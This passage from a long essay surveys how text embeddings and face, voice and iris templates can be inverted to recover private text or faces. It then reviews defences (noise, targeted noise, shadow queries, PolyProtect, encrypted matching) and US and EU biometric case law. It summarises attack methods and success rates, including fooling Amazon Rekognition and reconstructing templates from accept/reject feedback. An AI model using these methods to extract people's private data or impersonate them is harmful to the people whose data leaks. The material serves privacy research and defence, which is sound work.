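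Keeping the embedding model secret therefore gives limited protection. So far, attackers without access to the model have recovered topics, names and fragments instead of exact sentences. Secrecy works best for small databases, so a company with millions of stored vectors should not rely on it.

### Adding noise, and removing it again

A company can also add a small random amount to each number in its vectors. These amounts usually come from a normal distribution with a standard deviation (σ) of 0.01, which shifts a 768-number vector of length 1 by a distance of about 0.28.

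In *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases*, Feng, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how much this noise reduces search quality on ten search collections. They used NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the results. The average was 0.431 without noise and 0.429 with it, and the largest loss on any collection was 0.013. Against the ordinary vec2text attack, the noise cut the average single-word overlap between the original text and the reconstruction from 0.91 to 0.40, where 1 is a perfect match.

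Rounding has a similar effect. Seputis and colleagues rounded each number in a vector to one of 256 values, which lowered NDCG by at most 0.005 on five collections. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures the overlap of word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU fell from 59 to 19 on a collection of arguments, but only from 36 to 27 on questions from Quora. They warn that an attacker who knew about the rounding could train on rounded vectors.

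Wang, Cui and colleagues showed in *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (August 2026) that an attacker can adapt to noise too. They first explain why noise defeats vec2text. If the embedding service adds fresh noise every time, the embeddings of the target and the guess contain different noise, and the difference between them contains noise from both. As the guess improves, the real difference shrinks but the noise does not, so the corrector ends up responding mostly to noise.

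Their attack cleans both vectors before comparing them. Normally, training a program to remove noise requires clean examples, which their attacker does not have. A result in statistics called Stein's unbiased risk estimate avoids the problem. Let z be the clean vector, y the noisy one, d the number of entries and h the cleaning program. Then, on average over the noise:

‖h(y) − z‖² = ‖h(y) − y‖² + 2σ² div h(y) − dσ²

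The left side is the error that the attacker wants to reduce but cannot see. The attacker can calculate everything on the right from noisy vectors alone. The first term measures how far the program moves the vector, and div h(y) measures how strongly the program's output responds to small changes in its input. The attacker can estimate σ to within about 1% by embedding the same text ten times.

| Attack, with noise of 0.01 unless stated | BLEU, GTR-base | BLEU, GTE-base |
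|---|---|---|
| vec2text on vectors without noise | 62.5 | 43.9 |
| vec2text trained on clean vectors | 13.5 | 8.5 |
| vec2text trained on noisy vectors | 19.2 | 12.5 |
| Denoising attack | 48.8 | 31.5 |

On GTR-base, the denoising attack recovered more than two thirds of the quality lost to noise. The attack was trained at a noise level of 0.01, and doubling the noise to 0.02 lowered its BLEU score only to 39.7. Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker could get only noisy vectors from the embedding service. An attacker with a clean copy of an open model would probably do better.

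This noise level became standard because it stopped the attacks of the time and barely affected search. Meeting a strict differential privacy limit would require much more noise, but the protection would then hold under any later processing, including denoising.

### Noise aimed at particular facts

If only some facts in a text are sensitive, a company could add more noise to the parts of the vector that encode them. In *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks*, Tsai, Hsiao and colleagues (2026) start with a list of words to protect, such as names or diseases. They embed sentences with and without those words, and train a program to find the positions in the vector that best separate the two versions. They then add most of the noise to those positions. The method satisfies a relaxed form of differential privacy, in which the protection weakens as two texts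 become more different.

Their results on FiQA, a collection of financial questions and answers, show the tradeoff between reducing leakage and preserving search quality. A smaller ε means more noise. "Leakage" is the percentage of sensitive words that vec2text predicted correctly, and search quality is scored from 0 to 100.

| ε | Leakage, even noise | Leakage, targeted noise | Search quality, even noise | Search quality, targeted noise |
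|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 77.4 | 77.4 | 33.6 | 33.6 |
| 40 | 68.9 | 68.1 | 33.5 | 33.9 |
| 20 | 55.7 | 53.4 | 32.2 | 32.7 |
| 10 | 35.2 | 31.6 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| 5 | 12.6 | 8.5 | 10.6 | 14.9 |

Targeting helps but does not remove the trade-off. At an ε of 20, search quality barely drops, but the attack still recovers more than half of the sensitive words. At an ε of 10, leakage falls to about a third, and search quality drops by 30%.

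The benefit was greater on clinical notes. At an ε of 10, targeted noise cut leakage of the patient's sex from 88% to 28%, compared with 43% for even noise. It cut leakage of diseases from 70% to 18%. Random guessing would get a patient's sex right about half the time, so a score of 28% means that vec2text often failed to produce the right word. The vector may still contain evidence of the patient's sex. In another test at this setting, a simpler attack that only predicts which words are present found 30% of the sensitive words, while vec2text found 19%. None of the three attacks that Tsai and colleagues compared tries to remove the noise first.

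Someone also has to specify the sensitive words in advance, as with the censoring methods that Song and Shmatikov tested. Protecting one word does give other words some protection. When Tsai and colleagues protected the name of a single weekday, leakage fell by 76% for that word, 46% for similar words and 12% for unrelated ones.

### Storing questions instead of documents

Feng and colleagues propose replacing the document's vector in the database with vectors of questions the document could answer. A language model writes the questions, a program picks ten varied ones, and the database stores the vectors of these "shadow queries" in random order. When the vector of a user's search is close to one of them, a separate table shows which document that question belongs to.

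On the ten collections, average NDCG fell from 0.431 to 0.415, a loss of about 4%. The effect varied widely. Search improved from 0.243 to 0.281 on scientific claims but fell from 0.412 to 0.337 on arguments. Word overlap between the reconstructions and the original documents averaged 0.27, compared with 0.40 with plain noise. The overlap rose to 0.34 when the attacker knew how the defence worked and could try to combine several questions about one document.

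A recovered question can be harmful even if it has little overlap with the document. If a note records Daniel's heart condition, a useful shadow query might be "What heart condition does Daniel have?" Together, the ten questions contained 48% to 80% of the words in a typical document, depending on the collection. The method suits a company that distrusts its database provider, but it does not help one that wants to delete the text, since the documents must be kept somewhere for search to return them.

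### Encryption and access control

Encryption protects vectors on a stolen disk or in transit. It doesn't reduce search quality, because the decrypted vectors are identical to the originals. But an ordinary vector database has to decrypt them before it can compare them, so an intruder in the running system may still be able to copy them. Cryptographers have methods for comparing vectors without decrypting them, but these need much more computing power.

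Disguises that need less computation and leave the search results unchanged tend to be weak because they preserve relationships between the vectors that an attacker can use. One proposal multiplies every vector by a secret number, but Feng and colleagues note that an attacker can undo this by rescaling each vector to length 1. A secret rotation of all the vectors would also preserve every similarity, but Dar's method is designed to find such a rotation.

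Elaasar and Lopes recommend giving stored embeddings the access controls and retention periods that would suit the original text. This too leaves search quality intact, and it does not depend on predicting the next attack. It does mean that companies can no longer treat embedding a message as anonymising it. If a company has promised to delete a customer's message, it should also delete the vector, as Google does with the face models made from a deleted photo. For most companies, these controls are a better starting point than adding noise, which they can still do in case someone steals the database.

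### How length and subject limit recovery

Long texts are much harder to recover from embeddings than short ones. Seputis and colleagues ran one attack on several collections embedded with OpenAI's older model, text-embedding-ada-002. The recovered text had a BLEU score of 95 for Quora questions averaging 16 tokens, 58 for web passages averaging 72 tokens, and 8 for news articles cut to 128 tokens. In a separate test on web passages of about 81 tokens, the attack recovered 8% of the passages exactly.

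Part of this limit comes from the attack rather than the vector. An attack model trained on passages of up to 128 tokens recovered just 5% of 32-token passages exactly, whereas Morris and colleagues had reported 61% with an unreleased model trained for 32-token passages. By the earlier arithmetic, 128 tokens need at most about 1,900 bits, a small part of the space in a vector. That doesn't prove the vector contains the exact wording, but it suggests today's limit may not be permanent.

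The company also partly controls the length of the text it embeds. Systems that retrieve passages for a language model usually split documents into pieces and embed each piece separately. Shorter pieces can make search more precise, but they make each vector easier to invert. Chat messages and search queries are short even without being split.

A text's subject affects how well it can be recovered from its embedding, even when length is held constant. With OpenAI's newer model, Elaasar and Lopes recovered health-related prompts nearly five times as often as code. Wang and colleagues found that, without noise, vec2text scored a BLEU of 81 on a set of toxic prompts and 10 on news reports, though the news reports were also longer.

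Text with little ordinary meaning, such as a password, is harder to recover from an embedding, but it can sometimes be recovered. Seputis and colleagues embedded passwords from a real leak, 1,000 at each of three levels of strength. The attack on OpenAI's older model recovered 36% of the easy passwords, 22% of the medium ones and 4% of the hard ones, without any special training on passwords. The attack on GTR-base recovered none. The researchers embedded each password on its own, and a password inside a long support message would probably be harder to extract.

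## How face, voice and iris templates are made, matched and protected

Suppose Daniel registers his face with his bank so that he can log in without a password. The bank's software makes and uses his biometric template in five steps:

1. It finds the face in the picture and crops it.
2. It rotates and scales the crop so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions. Otherwise a tilt of the head could change the result.
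3. A network turns the crop into a vector, often of 512 numbers, which the bank stores with Daniel's name as his template.
4. When someone later tries to log in as Daniel, the software repeats these steps on a new picture and calculates the cosine similarity between the two vectors.
5. If the similarity exceeds a threshold, the bank lets the person in.

In verification, the software compares a face with the template for one claimed identity. In identification, nobody claims an identity, so the software compares the face with every template on file.

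Voice systems similarly use a network to turn a recording of any length into a fixed-length vector. Iris software usually unrolls the ring around the pupil into a strip and records its pattern as a string of bits. It then compares two strings by counting the bits that differ. About half differ when the strings come from different eyes, and far fewer when they come from the same eye. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2025) explain in *IDFace* that face templates are harder to protect than iris templates because cryptographic tools handle bits more easily than the decimal numbers in a face vector.

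### False matches and false non-matches

Two pictures of Daniel never give exactly the same vector, so the threshold has to allow for some difference. A false match occurs when the system accepts someone else as Daniel, and a false non-match when it rejects Daniel himself. Raising the threshold makes false matches rarer and false non-matches more common.

Stragapede, Merrick and colleagues (2025) measured both errors in *Securing Face and Fingerprint Templates in Humanitarian Biometric Systems*, using photographs of 942 people from a field project in Ethiopia. When the threshold let through one stranger in 1,000, the system wrongly rejected about 40 of every 1,000 genuine attempts. When it let through one in 10,000, it rejected about 57.

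Identification needs a stricter threshold because it makes many comparisons. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, searching for Daniel among a million strangers would return about 1,000 wrong people. At one in a million, it would return about one. Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026) note in *Breaking High Confidence* that NIST reports results at the one-in-a-million rate, and that Amazon advises police using its Rekognition service to require a confidence score of at least 99 out of 100.

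### Turning a template back into a face

*LBFTI* (2026), which presents one method of reconstructing faces, assumes that an attacker could obtain a template from a leaked database, an internal breach or an intercepted transmission. In *DiffMI*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses one stolen template, or embedding, and a copy of the network that made it, but no photograph or name. An ordinary image generator produces random faces, and the attack adjusts the most promising ones until their embeddings nearly match the stolen one. This took about 1.5 to 4.5 minutes per face on one graphics processor.

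The result is a new picture of what appears to be the same person. It does not reproduce the original photograph, because the embedding discards much of the detail that recognition does not need. Wang and colleagues compared each generated face with other photographs of the same person, using four recognition networks. They reported the average over all four, including the network they had attacked. Leaving that one out gives a better idea of whether the face would work elsewhere. These are the results for 100 people from LFW, a standard collection of face photographs:

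| Network that made the template | Matches, all four networks | Matches, other three only |
|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 74.5% | 66.5% |
| PartialFace | 84.4% | 79.6% |
| DCTDP | 92.9% | 90.7% |
| ArcFace | 94.7% | 93.1% |

In the ArcFace test, real photographs matched 99.6% of the time and randomly generated faces 0.06%. PartialFace and DCTDP were designed to resist inversion, but FaceNet, the oldest of the four networks, resisted it best.

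Ten volunteers also judged faces reconstructed from PartialFace templates. In 71.5% of cases, they said a reconstruction and a photograph of the target showed the same person. When they had to pick the target from three similar-looking people, they were right about 80% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

Wang and colleagues used a fairly lenient matching test, setting each threshold where false matches and false non-matches were equally common. A bank with a stricter threshold would accept fewer of the faces. The attack is also slower if the attacker can only send pictures to the network and see the resulting scores. In one such test, about 40% of the people became recognisable after 20,000 queries per face.

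A stolen face template can reveal personal traits even if the thief never reconstructs the face. Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel (2026) note in *A Deeper Dive into the Irreversibility of PolyProtect* that researchers have extracted sex, race, age and hair colour from face embeddings. A thief could use these traits to sort the people in a stolen file.

### Why a face template differs from a password

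Daniel can replace a leaked password but not his face. Face systems also cannot directly copy the hashing that protects stored passwords. A password system stores a hash, a scrambled version of the password that is impractical to reverse, and checks whether it matches the hash of what Daniel types. Even a tiny change in the input produces a completely different hash, and every picture of Daniel gives a slightly different vector, so the hashes of his templates would not match.

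*Deep CNN Face Matchers Inherently Support Revocable Biometric Templates* (2025) argues that an operator can still revoke a stolen face template by generating a new recognition model for that person, so that the template stops working in that system. But this does nothing about a face that someone has already reconstructed from the template. The DiffMI faces often matched under networks that weren't used to make them, so they would probably match under the new model too.

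### Controls on the template itself

Template protection means storing a transformed or encrypted template that the system can still match. It places the control on the derived artifact, whatever happens to the photographs. The international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets three requirements:

- Irreversibility: nobody can feasibly recover the original biometric data from the protected template.
- Unlinkability: nobody can tell whether protected templates in two databases belong to the same person.
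- Renewability: the operator can cancel a leaked template and make a different one from the same face.

Recognition also has to stay accurate enough to be useful, and this often conflicts with irreversibility.

### How PolyProtect works

PolyProtect transforms a face embedding with a secret key, usually a different one for each person. In its standard form it takes the numbers in the embedding, v, five at a time. The key consists of five coefficients, c, which are whole numbers between −50 and 50, and the exponents 1 to 5 in a random order, e. The first number in the protected template is:

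p₁ = c₁v₁^e₁ + c₂v₂^e₂ + c₃v₃^e₃ + c₄v₄^e₄ + c₅v₅^e₅

Daniel's embedding at the beach, simplified to three numbers, was (0.8, 0.6, 0). A key with coefficients 10, −20 and 5 and exponents 2, 1 and 3 turns it into 10 × 0.8² − 20 × 0.6 + 5 × 0³ = −5.6. A key with coefficients 4, 30 and −7 and exponents 1, 3 and 2 turns it into 9.68. The bank can therefore replace a leaked template by changing the key.

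PolyProtect then moves along the embedding to the next group of five. The 512 numbers become 103 if the groups do not overlap, or 255 if each group shares three numbers with the one before. The overlap preserves more information and makes recognition more accurate. When Daniel logs in, the bank applies his key to the new embedding and compares the two protected versions.

The 103 equations cannot determine Daniel's exact embedding, because infinitely many sets of 512 values satisfy them. But an attacker only needs an embedding close enough to Daniel's to pass as him, and can start from guesses that resemble typical face embeddings. Earlier tests used a program designed to reproduce the exact values in the protected template. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues assumed that the attacker had the key, and used a program designed to reproduce only the template's direction, which is all that cosine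 similarity measures. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, their program inverted between 68.5% and 100% of templates with random keys, depending on the photographs, the network and the overlap.

They then found a way to choose better keys. Their software generates a random key, attacks the resulting template, and tries another key if the attack succeeds. The table shows the results for one network, iResNet100, with an overlap of three and a false match rate of one in 1,000.

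| Photographs | Inverted, random keys | Inverted, selected keys | Genuine attempts rejected, no protection | Genuine attempts rejected, selected keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studio, 337 people | 98.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Phone, 70 people | 99.6% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| In a car, 197 people | 99.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% | 5.8% |

Across all tested settings at this false match rate, the attack inverted at most 4.4% of templates with selected keys. The loss of accuracy depended heavily on the setting. With another network and no overlap, the system rejected 20.3% of genuine attempts in the car, compared with 2.0% without protection.

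Selected keys clearly work better than random ones, but the software chose them because they defeated one particular program. Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues describe their attacker as the strongest found so far, and a stronger one could raise the inversion rate again. Renewal can also help an attacker. Stragapede and colleagues found that an attacker who collects several protected versions of one embedding is more likely to recover it. The bank should therefore make each replacement from a new photograph, although they did not test the effect of doing so.

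### When unlinkability gets in the way

Aid agencies want to detect people who register twice to collect double rations. Unlinkability makes this difficult, because two protected templates of the same person should look unrelated. In *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (October 2026), Krivokuća Hahn, Maceiras and Marcel found that software would miss about 90% of duplicate registrations if each registration used a different key.

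An agency using one key for everybody could find duplicates about as well as with unprotected templates. A random shared key left at least 91% of the templates open to inversion at a false match rate of one in 1,000. Keys selected in advance, using random numbers instead of faces, reduced this to between 0.1% and 1.1%. Accuracy with a shared key was slightly worse than with separate selected keys. A shared key also means that templates from the same person can be linked within the agency's own database, though another organisation could still use a different key.

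### Encrypted matching and matching on the device

Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer compare vectors without decrypting them, used to be too slow for large face databases. The IDFace method speeds it up by replacing each number in a stored template with −1, 0 or 1, so software can compare encrypted templates using only addition and subtraction. With it, Kim and colleagues searched a million encrypted templates in 126 milliseconds, about twice the time needed without encryption. A more accurate setting took 753 milliseconds. On standard tests, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

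IDFace uses two servers, one for the encrypted templates and one for the secret key. An intruder who steals only the database cannot read it, but one who also obtains the key can. The new picture's template reaches the first server unencrypted, so the encryption protects only the stored templates.

Encryption also cannot hide the system's answers. In *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) reconstructed templates knowing only whether the system accepted or rejected each attempt. Each answer shows whether a submitted vector falls inside the region that the system accepts as Daniel, and enough answers reveal the region's centre. The attack recovered between 97.6% and 100% of templates almost exactly. It took more than 10,000 attempts per template, or about 2,000 with the help of an AI model that generates realistic faces.

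Their attacker can submit any vector, has the recognition network and faces no limit on attempts. The attack begins with a false match, which takes an average of 1,000 attempts if the false match rate is one in 1,000, and a million if it is one in a million. A strict threshold therefore makes the attack harder, provided that the system reveals only whether each attempt matched. An attacker needs far fewer attempts when a service returns similarity scores. With 100 queries per person, Kim and colleagues created faces that Amazon's Rekognition accepted 92.8% of the time at a similarity threshold of 99. Operators can make both attacks harder by withholding scores and limiting attempts.

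Matching on a phone or smart card avoids the need for a central database. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) describes a card that stores a face as 64 or 128 bits and returns only a yes or no. A thief would have to steal each card to get its template. But in a small test with 55 people, the card rejected about 16% of genuine attempts at a false match rate of one in 100, which is far too many for most uses. An organisation that keeps no central record also can't check for duplicate registrations.

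Matching on the customer's own phone is usually the better choice for a bank, because the bank only needs to verify one person at a time. Encrypted matching suits an airport or border agency that has to search a large database and can keep the key on a separate, well-guarded server.

### Food aid on cheap phones

Humanitarian agencies often have neither option. Stragapede and colleagues, from Simprints, the Idiap Research Institute and the International Committee of the Red Cross, designed a system for distributing food, medicine and blankets. Staff use inexpensive phones without internet access, and each phone may hold many people's templates. A thief who steals a phone could get the templates, the software and the keys. The team rejected homomorphic encryption because it needs too much computing power and gives no protection once the thief has the key. They chose PolyProtect, with groups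 of seven numbers instead of five.

On the Ethiopian photographs, with an overlap of three and a false match rate of one in 1,000, the protected system accepted 97.7% of genuine attempts, compared with 96.0% without protection. The improvement came from the personal keys, which act like a second password. When impostors used the target's key, the share of genuine attempts accepted fell to 94.6%.

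Fingerprints from 119 people in Ghana show this more clearly. Without protection, the fingerprint system was barely better than guessing, with both error rates at about 40%. PolyProtect made it look accurate by reducing both rates to 6.5%, but they returned to 40.5% when impostors had the keys.

Stragapede and colleagues reported no successful inversions of the Ethiopian templates at this overlap, but they used the older attack program. The high inversion rates in the 2026 tests may not apply here because the settings were different, but the earlier result is no longer good evidence of safety. Selecting keys would probably help. At the recommended overlap, this takes about 12 to 30 minutes per person, which is too long to do while people queue to register, so the agency would need to prepare keys in advance.

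Irreversible templates also would not protect people in the example that Stragapede and colleagues give. When the Taliban took control of Afghanistan, they obtained biometric devices that the US Army had left behind and used the data to identify people with ties to the Army. Someone with a working device can scan a person at a checkpoint and see whether a record appears, without reconstructing any faces. To reduce that danger, an agency has to store fewer people's records on each device, delete records after a distribution, or keep the keys somewhere else, which is difficult without an internet connection.

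### Deleting only the photographs or only the template

Even if the bank deletes every picture of Daniel, anyone who gets his protected template, his key and the network can still test whether a new picture shows him. No protection scheme can prevent this, because the bank uses the same test to let him in. A thief who has the template but not the key can do much less, so the bank should store the two separately. It should also delete the template when Daniel closes his account.

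Deleting Daniel's template achieves less while photographs of him remain public, because anyone with a face-recognition network can make a new one from them. Deletion still stops the bank from recognising him, and it removes a record linking his face to a verified name and account, a link that a stranger's photograph of a crowd may not contain.

The same is true of voices, since many people have recordings of themselves online. Irises are different because scanners usually photograph them up close in near-infrared light, and an ordinary picture rarely shows enough detail. For many people, the only usable copies are the scans and templates held by the organisations that registered them, so deleting both leaves little for anyone else to match.

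## How biometric law separates a photograph from a template

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008 exempts photographs of faces but regulates what software derives from them. A company can store a person's photograph without asking, but it needs the person's written consent before it scans the geometry of their face. Few laws have regulated derived data for as long, and judges have spent about a decade deciding which data BIPA covers.

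Illinois passed its Biometric Information Privacy Act after the bankruptcy of Pay By Touch, a company that stored shoppers' fingerprints so they could pay with a finger. Under the act, a company that holds biometric data must publish a schedule for destroying it, and must destroy it once the original purpose is met or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. Before collecting the data, the company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release.

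People can sue without showing harm, for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per intentional or reckless one. *Fifth Circuit Reverses Dismissal Of Adtech Class Action On Narrow Grounds*, by Maatman, Donoho and colleagues, also covers an April 2026 ruling that limits the total each person can recover. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, held that a 2024 amendment allowing only one recovery per person applies to older cases too. One plaintiff had scanned his fingerprint at work about 1,500 times and could otherwise have claimed $7.5 million.

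### The definitions in Illinois and Europe

The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/10* defines a biometric identifier as a "retina or iris scan, fingerprint, voiceprint, or scan of hand or face geometry". It excludes photographs, along with signatures and physical descriptions such as height or eye colour.

BIPA also covers "biometric information". Ferrero's *Identifiable to Whom?* quotes the definition as "any information, regardless of how it is captured, converted, stored, or shared", if it is based on an identifier and used to identify someone. A company therefore cannot escape the law by converting a fingerprint into another format. But the definition does not cover anything derived from the items BIPA excludes, which include photographs.

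The GDPR also distinguishes photographs from biometric data. Article 4(14) defines biometric data as personal data "resulting from specific technical processing" of a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, which allows or confirms that person's unique identification. Although the article gives "facial images" as an example, under Recital 51 a photograph counts as biometric data only when it is processed by a specific technical means that allows unique identification or authentication.

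BIPA does not regulate the photograph itself. Under the GDPR the photograph is ordinary personal data, so Daniel may be able to have a company erase it. A template used to recognise him gets stronger protection under Article 9 of the GDPR, which forbids the processing unless he explicitly consents or another listed exception applies. Article 9 covers biometric data only when an organisation processes it to identify someone uniquely, while BIPA's definition of an identifier mentions no purpose.

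### Templates made from photographs

Companies first argued that BIPA does not cover templates made from photographs. In *Rivera v. Google*, Lindabeth Rivera had no Google Photos account. A friend photographed her with an Android phone, the phone uploaded the pictures, and Google's software made a template of her face. Google pointed out that BIPA excludes photographs and information derived from them, and argued that the law therefore covers only scans of a person who is physically present.

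In February 2017, Judge Edmond Chang refused to dismiss the case against Google. He reasoned that a face template can itself be a "scan of face geometry" and therefore an identifier. The exclusion of information derived from photographs would then not apply, because it limits only the definition of biometric information. The list of identifiers does not require the person to be present for the scan. Google later won the federal case because Chang found that the plaintiffs had shown no concrete injury.

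Other courts have agreed with him about templates. Myers (2025), in *The Death of Plain Meaning*, argues that these courts misread a statute that plainly excludes photographs. To keep companies from escaping the law, Myers proposes that the legislature amend it to cover photographs "that have the ability to generate" biometric data. But almost any clear picture of a face can generate a template, so the amendment would extend BIPA's consent rules to most photographs of people, including those in newspapers and school yearbooks. It would also remove the distinction that lets people take pictures freely.

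Chang's reading is better because the alternative would exempt most face recognition. A camera at a shop door also takes a picture before the software computes anything, so a company could avoid the law by saving that picture first. Clearview AI could have avoided it too, because it scrapes photographs from public websites before it computes what it calls "facial vectors" and lets customers search for a face. Maatman and colleagues describe a settlement of the lawsuit against Clearview that would have given each class member from Illinois ten shares of the proceeds, each member from California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else one. In July 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated the settlement because nobody had separately represented the people who were to receive one share.

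A law that regulates only templates leaves out stored photographs. A company could collect millions of labelled portraits, compute no templates, and have no duties under BIPA until someone ran a search. By the earlier calculation, making templates for a million photographs could then take less than three hours. The company would need consent at that point, but a buyer of the photographs in a state without a similar law might not. European law covers this case better because it also regulates the portraits.

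### Numbers that cannot name anyone

After the argument about origin had largely failed, companies argued that the numbers they computed from photographs could not identify anyone. On 13 June 2024, a federal judge in Illinois accepted a version of this argument in *Martell v. X*. The social network X used Microsoft's PhotoDNA to look for known images of child sexual abuse. PhotoDNA computes a hash of each picture and compares it with the hashes of known images. A hash is a short code, and PhotoDNA's changes little when someone resizes or recompresses the picture. Martell had uploaded a photograph of himself and argued that its hash was a scan of his face.

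The judge dismissed the claim because Martell had not plausibly alleged that PhotoDNA scans facial geometry or that its hashes could identify him. This was sensible, because PhotoDNA describes the whole picture, so two different photographs of Daniel would normally produce unrelated hashes. Someone with the hash of one photograph could use it to find copies of that photograph, but not to recognise Daniel anywhere else.

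Four days later, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided a harder case, *Zellmer v. Meta*. Clayton Zellmer did not use Facebook, but friends had uploaded pictures of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature found each face in an uploaded picture, cropped and aligned it, and turned it into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of Facebook users and suggested a name if one matched. Facebook had no template of Zellmer, and his signature existed for a fraction of a second.

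In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), a unanimous panel affirmed judgment for Meta on the collection claim. Judge Nelson, writing for the panel, reasoned that an "identifier" must identify, so a scan of face geometry falls outside BIPA if it cannot identify anyone. Zellmer argued that Facebook's system could predict gender and age. The court answered that gender narrows the candidates only to about half the population, and that Facebook's software had once matched Zellmer to a woman.

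The Ninth Circuit held that a company needs a person's consent for biometric data even if it has no relationship with them. It rejected one of the trial judge's reasons for ruling for Meta, which was that the company could not realistically get consent from every stranger in every uploaded photograph. People like Daniel can therefore have rights over photographs that someone else uploads, but only if the resulting numbers can identify them.

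### The dispute over Zellmer

The Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit* objects that the ruling confuses data that identifies someone with data that can be used to identify someone. The definition in *Rivera* included the second kind. A face signature alone doesn't reveal whose face it is, but Facebook could combine it with a friend's caption on the picture. Knowing someone's gender provides at most 1 of the about 33 bits of information needed to pick one person out of eight billion, but other records can supply the rest. If data had to identify a person without help from other data, very little would qualify, because even a fingerprint doesn't reveal whose it is until someone compares it with a labelled print.

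Ferrero accepts that an identifier must be able to identify someone, and objects mainly to how lower courts have applied *Zellmer*. Those courts have asked whether the company that collected the data could itself identify the person. Ferrero argues that the data should count as an identifier if anyone could use it to do so. Suppose a camera company computes templates of shoppers without knowing their names, then sells them to a data broker, which identifies the shoppers by matching the templates to labelled photographs. Under the lower courts' test, the camera company could avoid liability under BIPA even though its templates made the identification possible. The broker might be liable, but the shoppers would have to find out that it existed before they could sue.

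The Ninth Circuit's ruling can reasonably be defended on the facts, because Facebook had to compute a signature before it could tell whether a face belonged to a user, so it could not ask only non-users for consent in advance. The court said that under Zellmer's reading, Meta would have to abandon the service or face permanent liability. Mintz's *String Of Numbers Or Identifier* (2024) calls the ruling sophisticated and suggests it gives companies a plausible way to offer face matching. Nelson also limited the conclusion to "the record before us", according to MediaPost's *Court Sides With Meta In Biometric Privacy Battle Over 'Face Signatures'*.

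That limit matters because the court also wrote that nobody, including Facebook, can reverse-engineer a face signature to learn about a person, and that statement should not be applied to stored templates. The DiffMI attack described earlier could turn a stored template into a face that other recognition systems usually matched to the same person. Nobody could have done this to Zellmer's signature after Facebook discarded it, but a company that stores its templates cannot rule out such an attack.

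The result in *Zellmer* is therefore easier to defend than the reasoning. The numbers posed little danger to Zellmer because they disappeared almost at once, but they would have become dangerous if Facebook had kept them. Ferrero's test would probably leave the outcome unchanged, since she would confine the ruling to technologies like Facebook's face signatures. Her test would also cover the camera company. Considering how long a company keeps the numbers would improve the test further, because a stored template can identify someone later, when a labelled photograph turns up.

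Engineers can already design systems to satisfy the narrower test. Williams suggests in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains* that the decision may help businesses that scan faces for access control and discard the scans that match no one. That design also reduces the risk to strangers. Keeping the templates in one company and the names in another could satisfy the same test without reducing that risk.

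### Who controls a template on a phone

Samsung's Gallery app groups pictures by face and stores the face templates on the device. Samsung owners sued under BIPA, saying they could not turn the feature off. The Seventh Circuit affirmed the dismissal of their case on 7 August 2026. In *G.T. v. Samsung Electronics America*, Judge Lee (2026) assumed without deciding that BIPA covers the templates, and asked whether Samsung had them.

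BIPA's duties apply to a company that possesses biometric data, or that collects, captures or otherwise obtains it. Illinois courts had already interpreted these words as requiring control. The owners alleged that Samsung controlled the app, but they did not plausibly allege that it could access, modify or use the templates. They noted that the app could back up photographs to Samsung's cloud, but the court found no support for the idea that it backed up the templates too. Samsung's privacy policy said that the company "may collect" biometrics, which was too vague to support their claim.

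Lee compared the app to a camera lucida, an optical device that projects a person's image onto paper for tracing. The owner can make many accurate portraits with it, but the manufacturer does not control them. Lee acknowledged that the comparison has limits. Unlike the maker of an old drawing instrument, a phone manufacturer can use a software update to change what an app does with its data after the sale. The court ruled on the plaintiffs' allegations about Samsung's present control, so an update that uploaded the templates would raise a new question.

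The decision also went further than the Illinois precedent it relied on. In *Barnett v. Apple* (2022), a state appeals court rejected claims over the fingerprint and face locks on Apple devices. Duane Morris' *Illinois Appellate Court Affirms Dismissal Of BIPA Class Action Lawsuit* (2023) quotes the court's reasons, including that the features were optional and users could delete the data. Samsung's customers lost even though they said they could not disable face grouping.

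Mayer Brown's *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Does Not Reach Biometric Data* (2026) advises companies to create and store biometric data only on the user's device, send none of it elsewhere, and give themselves no way to access, modify or use it. It adds that letting users disable the feature and delete the data further reduces the legal risk. The control test therefore encourages a design that is also safer, because the company has no central database for a thief to steal or a government to demand.

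But the test does not protect Daniel, whose face is on Maria's phone. *Barnett* treats the user as the one who captures the data, which made sense there because users were scanning their own fingers and faces. When Maria's phone scans Daniel, the same reasoning would make her the collector. BIPA's definition of a private entity includes individuals, so on a literal reading she might owe him a written notice and a retention schedule, though lawsuits between friends over photo albums seem unlikely. The GDPR avoids the problem by exempting purely personal or household activity, which also leaves Daniel without a remedy against Maria.

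### Encrypted faceprints on Apple's servers

*Doe v. Apple*, a lawsuit over Apple's Photos app, tests how the control requirement applies when templates leave the phone. In June 2026, Judge Nancy Rosenstengel certified three classes of Illinois citizens. 9to5Mac's *Judge greenlights multi-billion-dollar class action over Apple Photos’ face recognition* reproduces the class definitions, and Cult of Mac gives the approximate size of each class.

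| Class | Who belongs to it | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Local device | People whose own Apple device put a picture of them in a People album since September 2016 | 6.5 million |
| iCloud | People with an album tagged with their own name, and iCloud photo storage, since September 2016 | 1 million |
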